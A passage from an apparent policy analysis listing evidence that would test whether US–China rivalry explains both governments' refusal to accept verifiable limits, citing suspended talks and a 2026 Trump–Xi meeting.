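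- **A refusal despite safe inspections:** If either government rejected a limit that inspectors could verify without exposing secrets, because the other might gain, rivalry would explain the refusal better than verification.
- **A real alert:** If one country promptly reported a serious incident that embarrassed it, this would show that rivals can share damaging information. It would count only modestly against the thesis, because sending a warning does not require giving up an advantage.
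- **A suspension of the talks:** If either side stopped them over chips or Taiwan, this would support the thesis. China has done so before. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.
- **Continued refusal after relations improve:** If the United States and China became friendly and still rejected limits, doubt about the danger, free-riding or lock-in would explain the refusal better than rivalry.

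An agreement that followed a lasting improvement in relations would not count against the rivalry thesis, which predicts that restraint becomes easier as rivalry fades. That improvement may already have begun. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in November, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.
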